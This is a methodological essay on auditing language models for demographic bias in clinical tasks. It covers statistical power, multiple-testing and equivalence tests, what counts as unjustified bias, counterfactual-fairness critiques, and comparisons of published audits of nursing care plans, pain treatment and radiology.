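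*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) provides direct evidence that these sources matter when models do the scoring. It breaks down the variance in safety ratings that three models gave 141 chatbot answers. Differences between the judges accounted for 44 percent of the variance, and differences in how they scored particular answers accounted for another 17 percent. In this example and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones. Using three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49 percent, at nine times the cost of a single judge and wording. Adding two more wordings and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the single-judge, single-wording cost.

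If an audit has many vignettes, one letter per group per vignette is enough to estimate the average gap between groups, but not to identify which vignettes produce it. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that a single output mixes the effect of the prompt with random variation.

The confidence interval also depends on the choice of random effects. Vohra and Ravikiran included random effects for the application, the name and the group of applications ranked together. The application effect allows some applications to score higher overall, as *V* does here. An auditor who includes *V* but leaves out *D* assumes that the gap is the same in every vignette. If the gap varies, the confidence interval will be too narrow.

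A mixed-effects model treats the vignettes as a random sample, but auditors usually write the vignettes themselves. The research methods blog Data Colada criticises earlier advice on this subject for assuming that any set of stimuli is representative, and argues that researchers should instead choose stimuli that make clear why an effect occurs. A hospital that wants to know how large the gap will be among its own patients should still draw cases at random from its records. A researcher who wants to know whether sex alone changes the letters should choose conditions for which good advice is the same for women and men.

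### Correcting for 24 tests

In the nursing audit, Bai and colleagues also ran 24 tests, comparing eight pairs of groups on three qualities. If none of the groups differed, we would expect about one p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The chance of at least one would be about 70 percent if the tests were independent.

The researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the themes in the care plans. This correction limits the expected share of false positives among the results counted as significant. To apply it, a researcher ranks the P values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold, equal to its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The researcher then finds the largest P value that is within its threshold and counts that result, and every result with a smaller P value, as significant.

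The article gives corrected values for the themes but ordinary P values for the expert scores, which suggests that the P values for the scores were not corrected. The table applies the same correction to those P values, a calculation that is not in the article.

| Rank | Comparison | Reported P value | Threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men and women, safety | < 0.001 | 0.0021 | yes |
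| 2 | Urban and rural, completeness | < 0.001 | 0.0042 | yes |
| 3 | Low and middle income, completeness | < 0.001 | 0.0063 | yes |
| 4 | Urban and rural, applicability | 0.001 | 0.0083 | yes |
| 5 | Low and middle income, applicability | 0.002 | 0.0104 | yes |
| 6 | Urban and rural, safety | 0.048 | 0.0125 | no |
| 7 | Ages 18–29 and 30–49, applicability | 0.05 | 0.0146 | no |

The order of the first three is arbitrary because the article gives no exact P values for them. The other 17 results were not significant even before correction. Correcting the eight tests for each quality separately leaves the same five results significant. The confidence intervals in the article's text imply slightly smaller P values for the last two rows, about 0.03 each, but those results would still not be significant after correction.

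Losing the sixth result matters because the claim that socially advantaged patients received less safe plans rested on it alone.

The five remaining differences are unlikely to be due to chance variation in the plans GPT-4 wrote. The correction can't show that they would appear with another vignette or other nurses, because the P values don't account for variation between vignettes or between nurses.

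Correction for multiple tests is simplest when researchers list their tests in advance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends a correction that limits false discoveries when a set of exploratory tests has clear bounds. When researchers keep adding analyses, it advises them to report estimates with confidence intervals and not call any of them significant.

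### What adjustment does in a crossed design

Bai and colleagues describe the gaps as adjusted for the other sociodemographic factors. This adjustment would be essential in a study of real patients, whose income and education tend to be correlated.

In this audit, the researchers assigned the traits in a crossed design, which kept them from confounding one another. Across all 9,600 plans, a linear regression would give the same gap between men and women with or without the other four traits. The 500 scored plans were slightly uneven, with 260 for urban patients and 240 for rural patients, so adjusting for the traits could correct small imbalances. Adjustment can also make the estimates more precise by explaining some of the variation in scores.

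Adjustment doesn't address the more serious problems with the comparison. If the nurses knew each patient's sex and judged women's plans more strictly, adding income and education to the regression would leave that bias in place. Adjustment also can't separate the effect of a trait from the effect of anything else its wording suggested to the model. It therefore adds much less reassurance in a crossed audit than in a study of hospital records.

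### What a non-significant result rules out

An audit's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. That chance is 80 percent when the true difference is about 2.8 times the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for calculating in advance the sample size needed to compare two models, and an auditor can do the same for two groups of patients.

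Bai and colleagues used a power analysis to choose their sample of 500 plans, but they don't state in the main text how large a difference they wanted to detect. The confidence intervals imply that the audit could reliably detect gaps of about 0.11 points between men and women or between urban and rural patients, and about 0.16 points between age groups.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. Suppose the true urban gap in safety were 0.05 points. The estimated gap would be significant less than a quarter of the time, and only when chance had pushed it above 0.08, so every significant result would exaggerate the true gap by at least 60 percent.

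The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that the groups are equal. Suppose the physicians score 20 discharge letters for each sex, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and find a gap of 0.05. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.37. The researcher could accurately report no significant difference, even though the data are compatible with a gap larger than any in the nursing audit.

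An equivalence test is more useful because it can show that any gap is too small to matter. The researcher first sets the smallest gap that would matter, say 0.10 points in either direction, then tests whether the gap is below 0.10 and, separately, whether it is above −0.10. If both tests are significant at the 5 percent level, the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between those limits, and the researcher can conclude that any gap is smaller than 0.10 points.

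Four results from the nursing audit, none of them statistically significant in the article, show the difference. The table gives their 90 percent intervals, calculated from the published 95 percent intervals, and uses a margin of 0.10 only for illustration.

| Comparison | Gap | 90% interval | Within ±0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over against 30–49, completeness | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 | no |
| Higher against lower education, completeness | −0.07 | −0.14 to 0.00 | no |
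| Higher against lower education, safety | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 | yes |
| High against middle income, completeness | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.09 | yes |

The result for elderly patients rules out very little because its 95 percent interval reaches 0.21, which is almost the size of the significant gap of 0.22 between urban and rural patients. The result for education and safety is more informative because it limits any gap to less than a tenth of a point for this vignette and these nurses.

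Researchers should set the equivalence margin before seeing the scores, by judging how large a difference would matter to patients. Otherwise they could choose a margin just wide enough for the test to show equivalence. In their audit of pain treatment, Young and Matthews reported the instability floor, the smallest detectable effect and equivalence margins alongside their estimates, so readers can distinguish evidence that an effect is small from a failure to detect it.

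Showing that two groups' scores are nearly equal takes a large audit. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a researcher would need about 430 letters per group to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the gap is within 0.10 points, if the true gap is zero. That estimate accounts only for variation between letters.

If the gap also varies between vignettes, adding letters without adding vignettes eventually stops improving power. Judd and colleagues show the same limit in studies with a fixed number of stimuli, where power can level off well below 100 percent however many people take part. If the gap varies between vignettes with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, as in the earlier example, an audit with ten vignettes can't get its standard error below 0.06, even with unlimited letters and physicians. It would detect a true gap of 0.10 no more than about one time in three. An equivalence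 test with a margin of 0.10 would usually fail even if the average gap were exactly zero. To succeed 80 percent of the time in that case, the auditor would need at least 35 vignettes.

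## When a difference in scores counts as bias

Suppose physicians rate the discharge letters without knowing the patients' sex, and the men's letters score higher by more than chance would explain. Calling this difference bias requires further argument, because the word usually implies that a difference is unjustified, and often that it harms someone. A researcher who calls it bias could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

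| Claim | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal text | The letters differ by more than a repeated or reworded request would produce | Men's letters more often mention returning to work |
| Unequal quality | One group's letters serve the patients less well | Women's letters more often omit the warning about numb fingers |
| Unjustified treatment | Nothing about the case calls for the difference | A tight cast can damage a nerve in either patient |
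| Harm | Someone ends up worse off | A woman ignores the numbness and loses feeling in a finger |

Letters can differ and be equally good. One might tell the patient to squeeze a soft ball and another to make a fist ten times an hour, and a physician could give both a 5. Identical letters can also be worse for one group. If neither letter mentions bone strength, the omission matters more for the woman, given her higher risk of osteoporosis, but you couldn't detect this by comparing the texts.

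Harm is the hardest claim to support because an audit examines only the model's output. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that GPT-4o was less accurate for women in 16 percent of sampled cases and more accurate for them in 6 percent. For several heart conditions, the model ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher as a possible diagnosis for women than for men with identical symptoms. This could delay a heart test, but the researchers did not measure delays and say that the clinical significance is not yet established. A doctor might also correct the ranking before it affected a patient.

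### Differences that the case justifies

Older kidneys often clear drugs more slowly, so a lower dose of some painkillers for an 80-year-old is a warranted difference. Other differences by age are harder to classify. In the nursing audit by Bai and colleagues, plans for elderly patients were 33 percent more likely to cover pain and medication. Older heart patients tend to take more medicines, which can interact, so some extra attention makes sense. But every patient in the vignette had the same failed needle, which would hurt a young patient too.

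Bai and colleagues note that nurses may stereotype older patients as fragile and overprotect or undertreat them. Because their coding recorded only whether a theme appeared, it can't distinguish a sensible reminder to check kidney function from an unfounded assumption that the patient has arthritis. To tell these apart, someone would have to read the passages and compare them with guidance for each age group.

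If expert raters know the patient's age and judge each plan by what that patient needs, a warranted difference in the text of the plans should not affect the scores. For example, an appropriately lower dose for an older patient should earn the same score as a higher dose for a younger one. A gap in these scores therefore suggests that the model served one group less well, which is much harder to justify than a difference in text.

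In the nursing audit, the plans for elderly and middle-aged patients received almost the same safety scores, despite the differences in content. We would expect this if those differences were warranted or unimportant, but also if the plans reflected assumptions about older people that the nurses shared.

### From the cue to the content to the score

In the nursing audit's largest safety gap, men's plans outscored women's by 0.34 points. GPT-4 may associate a man who insults a nurse with physical danger, so when the prompt contains the cue "male", it writes more about managing aggression, such as keeping a clear path to the door. The nurses would then give the plan a higher safety score because it contains that advice.

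In the published figures, men's plans covered safety management more often, which supports part of this explanation. But the article's main text does not give the share of that content that concerned aggression, and some of it could have been about infection or bleeding. The difference in frequency is also too small to explain most of the 0.34-point gap. Even if a safety passage added a full point to a plan's score, that difference would account for only about 0.09 points. Safety content could explain more of the gap if the men's passages were also longer or better.

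To measure how much the aggression advice affects scores, the researchers could delete it from some of the men's plans, add it to some of the women's, and have new nurses score the original and edited versions without knowing the patients' sex. Comparing existing plans with and without the advice would be less reliable, because plans that include it may be better in other ways.

Even if the evidence supported the whole path, the model could be following either a stereotype or sound practice. Both patients in the vignette have already insulted a nurse, so the relevant question is whether men who do so go on to threaten or hit staff more often than women who do so. Hospital incident records might answer it, but general figures on violence by men and women in hospitals would not. Bai and colleagues offer no evidence on the question.

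A real difference in risk might still not justify the difference in the plans. Advice on calming an angry patient takes only a few lines, and a nurse facing an abusive woman needs it too. If 4 percent of abusive men and 2 percent of abusive women became violent, a sensible plan would include the advice for both. Having a security guard stand by is more intrusive, so the level of risk would matter more.

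Researchers could also vary the patient's behaviour, making the patient calm in one version, insulting in another, and threatening to hit the nurse in a third. A model that responds to behaviour should write most about aggression when the patient is threatening, whether the patient is a man or a woman. If it wrote more about aggression for a calm man than for a threatening woman, a stereotype would be the better explanation.

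The men may not even have benefited. The nurses scored three qualities from a US Institute of Medicine framework, which defines safety as avoiding injury to patients. A passage about protecting staff could raise the safety score without making the patient safer, and a man whose plan treats him as dangerous may get colder care. Scoring the patient's safety and the nurse's separately would show which of them the extra content protects.

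### Should a model ignore the group?

Many auditors use invariance as their standard, meaning that the output should stay the same when only a protected attribute such as race or sex changes. McCalla and colleagues applied this standard, which is in line with the idea of counterfactual fairness, to psychiatric diagnosis. The models almost always diagnosed anorexia when the vignettes described it clearly, but when the symptoms were ambiguous, the odds of an anorexia diagnosis were less than half as high for women as for men.

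That result shows both the appeal and the limits of invariance. Clinicians have historically missed anorexia in men. The models reversed this bias, and under an invariance standard, that reversal is also a fault. But anorexia is more common in women, and a doctor unsure between two diagnoses may reasonably consider how common each is among similar patients, which a strict invariance standard forbids.

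Invariance is easy to test, spares the auditor from deciding which differences matter, and fits a widespread idea of discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction (2025)* finds the same causal notion of discrimination in audit studies, fairness criteria for algorithms and US law.

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model can do well on such tests and still get facts wrong, for example by answering that US military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

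They wrote eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One question asks whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, which US law allows. They then calculated two scores:

difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

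Here A is the number of times the model correctly singled out a group, and F is the number of times it singled one out when it should have treated both alike. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 for difference awareness. It scores only 0.5 for contextual awareness because it also singles out a group in 1,000 cases where it should have treated both alike.

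Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on older fairness tests scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always lowered difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

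Half of the question sets depend on values, such as whether to increase the number of Black Americans in an occupation where they are underrepresented. Someone who rejects one of these values will also reject the answers based on it. Wang and colleagues let users choose which sets to apply. The questions also leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently, so the scores can't show how well a model adapts a care plan.

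A newer study, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), disputes why models do badly on these questions. It suggests that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. The researchers had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, first decide whether the group should matter and then answer. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But difference awareness can rise just because a model distinguishes between groups more readily, so this result alone doesn't show better judgement.

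Zhang and colleagues also looked for the internal units (neurons) involved. They gave a model the same question with either "difference" or "equal treatment" inserted as the result of the first step, and noted which neurons responded most differently. Switching off the neurons linked to "difference" lowered difference awareness by 17 percent on average, far more than switching off random neurons. This is some evidence that models represent the distinction internally, although the neurons may partly be responding to the inserted label.

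An audit should include some cases in which good care differs between groups. If every vignette calls for equal treatment, a model that ignores age and sex will get a perfect result. A case in which the dose should depend on age would reveal that the model ignores age even when it matters.

### Can anyone change only a person's race?

Some scholars reject the comparison behind invariance. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) discusses a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. As in an audit, Murphy changes the signs of race and observes what happens. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can do this, but argues that the method rests on a misunderstanding of race.

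She argues that slavery, segregation and other practices created racial categories and gave them their meaning. Changing a person's race, unlike changing their height, would therefore change what their other characteristics mean, so two people who match on everything but race are still not alike in the relevant sense. She also calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an act, as "cruel" does. On her view, a causal effect alone can't establish discrimination, because we also need an account of what the group is and what fair treatment of it would be.

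Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to sex. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women got in. The gap disappeared within departments, because women more often applied to the competitive ones. A standard causal diagram separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through the choice of department. This assumes we can change one link without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a society, so we can't remove them and still be talking about sex. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that counterfactual tests of fairness may require an incoherent theory of categories such as race.

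The usual reply is that an experiment doesn't have to change anyone's race. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes studying the effect of perceiving a trait instead of the effect of having it, so that the treatment occurs at a definite time, when the decision-maker forms the perception. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) divides race into elements, some of which researchers can manipulate, and argues that experiments can study exposure to a racial cue. A matched-profile audit fits this description well because a researcher can replace "woman" with "man" in a prompt.

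Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving race changes how people see everything else. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. They also imagine a woman waving a stick and muttering in a society that believes in witches. Onlookers see the same movements as either a witch casting a spell or someone talking to herself, depending on her hat.

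The nursing vignette may work the same way. The sentence about the patient insulting the nurse is identical in every version, but a model might treat it as a sign of danger when the patient is a man and of distress when the patient is a woman. If so, we could not neatly separate the effect of the patient's sex from the effect of the insult.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state what they think a perception of race includes and which treatment they consider just. Those statements would justify, for example, a decision to hold social class constant. Greiner and Rubin's reply is enough to support the claim that a cue changed the output. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object when a researcher then calls that effect discrimination without giving a moral reason, but they don't claim that testing for discrimination is impossible.

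### Deciding beforehand what is acceptable

Auditors who decide whether a difference is justified only after seeing the results can explain away any difference they find. Bellibatlu and colleagues have designed two safeguards for clinical audits. One is a registry, written before any model runs, that lists which differences are clinically defensible and in which direction. They finalized theirs in June 2026, two months before their first test.

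A patient with limited English may reasonably get an earlier follow-up appointment or more referrals, so the registry does not count differences in that direction as bias. The exemption is limited to that direction because a general one would also excuse harmful differences, such as a later appointment.

The registry has no exemption for insurance in decisions about pain relief or urgency, because the audit should catch differences in treatment based on insurance. It has no exemptions at all for stigmatising language. It also has none for age, because clinicians underestimate how urgently some older patients need care and overtreat others near the end of life. An exemption in either direction would hide one of those harms. As a result, a warranted difference by age can look like bias until someone examines the case.

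The researchers, rather than clinicians, decided what went into the registry. The registry also records the direction of a difference without limiting its size. For example, seeing a patient a day earlier because of limited English may be sensible, but calling the patient back every morning would not be.

They also draft a range of acceptable actions for each case from published guidelines, and a clinician who is not an author reviews it without knowing the patient's demographic group. Suppose the scale for pain relief runs from 0 (none) through 1 (an anti-inflammatory drug) and 2 (a weak opioid) to 3 (a strong opioid), and the clinician accepts 1 or 2 for a broken wrist. A model that gives the man 2 and the woman 1 has made two defensible choices. If it repeats this pattern across many cases, it is favouring men even though no single decision is wrong.

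Giving the woman no treatment would be a clinical error. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed a measure that compares only pairs of answers within the acceptable range, to separate sensitivity to the patient's group from poor clinical decisions. As they acknowledge, this excludes the worst undertreatment, so an audit also has to report how often each group's answers fall outside the range. Otherwise a model's result could improve when its borderline decisions become errors, because the measure leaves those errors out.

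The ranges are not ready for use. One geriatrician reviewed four drafts in August 2026, two of them outside her specialty, and had not returned a signed statement when the paper appeared. She pointed out that the pain scale can't represent combinations of drugs, which are common in practice. The software does not calculate the measure until clinicians have approved the ranges.

For a discharge letter or care plan, the range could be a list of required, optional and unacceptable advice. Clinicians might require every plan in the nursing vignette to cover the nurse's safety and leave family involvement optional. Where age or sex affects good care, as with a painkiller dose, they would need a separate list for each group. Independent clinicians can share a stereotype, so the lists should also cite guidelines or patient outcomes where these exist.

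### Why a gap does not identify its cause

The nursing audit changed only the patient's description, so it can't test Bai and colleagues' claim that the training data caused the differences. The table lists four possible causes and the evidence that would support each.

| Possible cause | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| Stereotypes in the training text | The gap exists before later tuning and shrinks when developers retrain the model without the stereotyped text |
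| Accurate medical patterns in the training text | The gap matches differences in what real patients need |
| Overcorrection in later tuning | The gap first appears, or changes direction, during tuning |
| The wording of the request | The gap disappears when the researcher asks for the plan differently |

Several of these causes could operate at once. Overcorrection is plausible in hiring. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, summarises a version of the teacher-hiring audit by Gaebler and colleagues that covered 11 models. The models rated women and members of racial minorities higher, reversing the traditional pattern. This result held when the researchers changed the prompt, described a mostly White school district or removed the interview transcripts. The wording of one prompt is therefore an unlikely cause, but the audit can't separate the effects of the training text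 from those of later tuning.

The anorexia result is similarly ambiguous. If the models had simply copied clinicians' habits, we would expect them to diagnose anorexia more often in women. Tuning may have overcorrected for those habits, or the models may have learned from articles warning doctors not to overlook the illness in men.

Examining a model's internal activity can narrow the possible explanations. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. When it invented patients with multiple sclerosis, 94 percent were female, compared with about 76 percent of real patients in the United States. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the word "Male" in a short sentence, then inserted that activity at one of the middle layers while the model processed the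 name of the disease.

The intervention did not make the invented patients male at normal strength, but at double strength every one was male. The published example was otherwise much the same. Race was harder to change and seemed to be spread over more of the model.

The researchers then applied the method to 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, after removing words that revealed the patient's sex. Inserting the activity for "Female" instead of "Male" made the model classify patients as at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often. For "Black" instead of "White", the difference was 8.25 points, though it varied considerably between prompts. Stating the group explicitly shifted the results in the same direction, by 3.6 and 4.3 points respectively.

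These experiments support the claim that the model's internal representation of sex affects its answers. They don't show how the model came to connect women with depression, or whether the connection is warranted. It may be, since doctors diagnose depression more often in women. Doubling the representation's activity may also have effects that don't occur in normal use.

Repeating the procedure on versions of a model saved before and after tuning would help show when the connection formed. Researchers can do this with OLMo, because its developers publish its training text and intermediate versions, but not with GPT-4, because OpenAI has not released its parameters.

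## What one model, prompt and scenario can show

Suppose the hospital's audit finds that letters for women score 0.3 points higher than letters for men. That result describes one generation pipeline writing about one broken wrist. It may be all the hospital needs if it will use that pipeline for similar patients. A claim about language models in general needs evidence from many pipelines, because the gap can differ from one to the next:

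Δ(G) = Δ(average) + u(G)

Here Δ(average) is the mean gap across all the pipelines of interest, and u(G) is the difference between one pipeline's gap and that mean. An audit of a single pipeline estimates the sum of the two and can't separate them. If the average gap is zero and the gaps in individual pipelines have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, about one pipeline in three would have a gap of more than 0.15 points in either direction. A researcher who tested one of these could measure its gap accurately and still be wrong to attribute it to language models as a whole.

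### What the audit holds constant

Anything that stays fixed during an audit could affect the gap. The table gives an invented example for each part of the discharge letter pipeline.

| Held constant | How changing it could change the gap |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer retrains the model to avoid stereotypes, and the gap shrinks or reverses |
| System prompt | A limit of 100 words makes the model leave something out, and it omits different advice for women and men |
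| Wording of the request | Asking for advice on going back to work invites assumptions about the patient's job |
| Vignette | The patient falls from a ladder instead of slipping on a step, so there is less reason to suggest a bone scan for the woman |
| Language | Many Spanish adjectives change with the patient's sex, so the text repeats the cue |
| Sampling settings | At temperature zero, a slight preference becomes the same choice every time |
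| Date | The provider replaces the model but keeps its name |

In all these examples, the change affects one group's letters more than the other's, which statisticians call an interaction. A change can also affect both groups equally. If a new model lowers the women's average from 4.2 to 3.2 and the men's from 3.9 to 2.9, both groups get worse letters on average, but the gap is still 0.3. A large difference in average scores between models therefore doesn't show that the models differ in bias.

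Interactions are hard to detect because the researcher has to compare two gaps, each with its own error. With 20 letters per group and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.16 for one gap and 0.22 for the difference between two. The audit could reliably detect a difference between the two pipelines' gaps only if the difference was about 0.6 points or more.

In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) show how much the model and the scenario can matter. They asked three Chinese models to invent patients with high blood pressure. Members of ethnic minorities made up 20.2 percent of Qwen's patients, 1.5 percent of Ernie's and none of Baichuan's, compared with 10.3 percent of real patients in China.

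The researchers also gave the models 19 clinical cases and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. In 11 cases, at least one of these changes significantly affected how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts considered most likely. Changing sex did so in eight cases and changing ethnicity in seven. Apart from an advantage for insured patients, the changes did not consistently favour any group. A researcher who had used only one case could have found an advantage for women, an advantage for men or no difference.

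### A pain audit across 24 configurations

Young and Matthews tested whether the same result holds across many pipelines. In their first study, they gave six cases of acute pain, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone, to four models that anyone can download. They had drafted the cases with Claude, and no clinician reviewed them. Each case appeared with every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, either stated or signalled through a name. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The researchers compared the answers for each group with those for White men on the same case and random seed.

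Their pilot shows how a vignette can hide a difference between groups. The vignette included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the models returned that number every time. The other two did so in 83 and 61 percent of their answers. A model that copies the patient's rating can't rate one group's pain higher than another's, so the researchers replaced the rating with a description of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

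No difference in the main part of the first study was significant after correction. When names were the cue, Gemma 3 seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than every other group's, mostly because of its ratings for one name, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than those for Todd Walsh, another White man's name.

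The second study covered 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. All 24 configurations answered the six original cases, and 17 of them also answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a set that a clinician wrote to test for bias in pain treatment. The researchers analysed 58,080 answers collected in early November 2026.

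None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second study was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six were significant after a weaker correction, applied separately to each set of seven comparisons with the same configuration, outcome and type of cue. All six favoured Black patients, and in each case the prompt stated the patient's race. In four of them, a model rated a Black patient's pain 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than a White man's. In the other two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often.

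Chance could explain the number of these results. The Q-Pain cases produced 102 sets of seven comparisons, and with a 5 percent error rate we would expect false positives in up to five sets. The six results come from five sets. Chance is a weaker explanation for why all six point the same way, although the models answered the same 50 cases and may have learned from similar text.

The configurations differed far more in how they treated everyone. In the Q-Pain cases, Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose for 6 percent of White men, and the smallest Llama model did so for 93 percent. The clinician chose the low dose in all 50 cases. The same model could also behave differently depending on how it was run. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 on the researchers' computer recommended the high dose 25 percentage points less often than a fuller copy on a company's servers, though the two gave nearly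 identical pain ratings. The servers also used different software and a different prompt template, so compression may not be the cause.

These differences are mostly in the baseline, with little evidence of changes in the gaps between groups. No gap differed significantly between the two copies of Gemma. Turning on reasoning made DeepSeek offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often, but across all the models with two reasoning settings, only one gap changed significantly. Without reasoning, DeepSeek rated pain 0.14 points higher for men with Black names than for men with White names, and reasoning lowered this gap by 0.21 points. The gaps for three other groups moved the same way, which suggests that much of the change was in the ratings for men with White names.

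### What the pain audit could not exclude

The evidence is strongest for pain ratings. All but one of the 238 differences in the Q-Pain cases were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on the 11-point scale.

The results on opioid decisions are less certain. Young and Matthews's first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. They cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men received an opioid, and their first study could have missed a gap that large. The second study was more precise. Of its 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid, 229 were equivalent to zero within a margin of 10 percentage points, and all were within a margin of about 16 points.

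The Q-Pain cases also left little room for a difference. An opioid was the expected answer in every case, and 9 of the 17 configurations offered one to at least 95 percent of White men. The cases can't show whether a model would refuse an opioid to one group more often when the decision was close, or prescribe one unnecessarily.

Pairing answers by seed didn't always help. Claude's provider did not accept a seed. Among 22 configurations that accepted one, 11 gave answers that were no more alike with the same seed than with different seeds.

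All the prompts were in English, used one wording and no system prompt, and asked for a short structured answer. The researchers saved each model's one-sentence explanation but did not analyse it. A model could pass this audit and still write worse discharge letters for one group.

### Different groups and different baselines

Several other medical audits did report differences. Omar, Soffer and colleagues published the largest one in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, and Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) summarises it. Omar also worked on a smaller one, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025). Two later audits tested models that read medical images: *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) and *Assessing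 and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026).

| Audit | Models | Cases | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Matthews | 17 | 56 pain cases | pain rating, opioid, dose |
| Mount Sinai | 9 | 1,000 emergency cases | urgency, tests, treatment, mental health assessment |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | 10 | 100 gastroenterology cases | type of illness, tests, endoscopy, mental health referral |
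| Saravi and colleagues | 3 | 705 dental X-rays | diagnosis, treatment, outlook, confidence |
| Horiuchi and colleagues | 3 | 286 radiology cases | whether the diagnosis was correct |

The Mount Sinai researchers gave each case 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the main patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple tests. A quirk of one model is therefore unlikely to explain them.

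Secondary accounts give different baselines for the study's most striking figure, which concerns mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that models recommended these assessments six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* compares LGBTQIA+ patients with other groups instead. These could be very different results. Suppose an assessment is appropriate for 5 percent of patients, and a model recommends one for 30 percent of LGBTQIA+ patients and 25 percent of everyone else. The model would be recommending assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six times as often as clinically indicated, but only 1.2 times as often as for other patients.

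Levartovsky and colleagues compared each group with a patient whose background the prompt did not mention. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients and about 1.5 times as high for low-income patients, unemployed patients and Black transgender women. The researchers did not examine how the ten models differed, so the result could reflect a moderate effect in all of them or a large one in a few. They also did not test other wordings of the prompt.

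These results don't contradict the pain audit, which did not vary income, housing or gender identity and included no questions about mental health. The studies also use different baselines. If mentioning any background makes a model more likely to refer a patient, it could refer Black and White patients equally often, but both more often than a patient whose background isn't given.

Saravi and colleagues found that including fields for race and sex can change a model's answer even when both are marked "Not stated". They sent each X-ray once with these fields and once without them. GPT-5.4's stated confidence changed for 369 of the 705 X-rays, and its recommended level of treatment changed for 78. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant change. A hospital whose software always includes these fields should therefore keep them in its audit.

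### Small effects and large samples

The dental audit by Saravi and colleagues found significant effects of race in all three models. On five-point scales, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the outlook for Black patients 0.055 points worse than for White patients, and GPT-5.4 recommended treatment that was 0.052 points more invasive for Hispanic patients. Moving one patient in 18 down by one category would produce a gap of 0.055.

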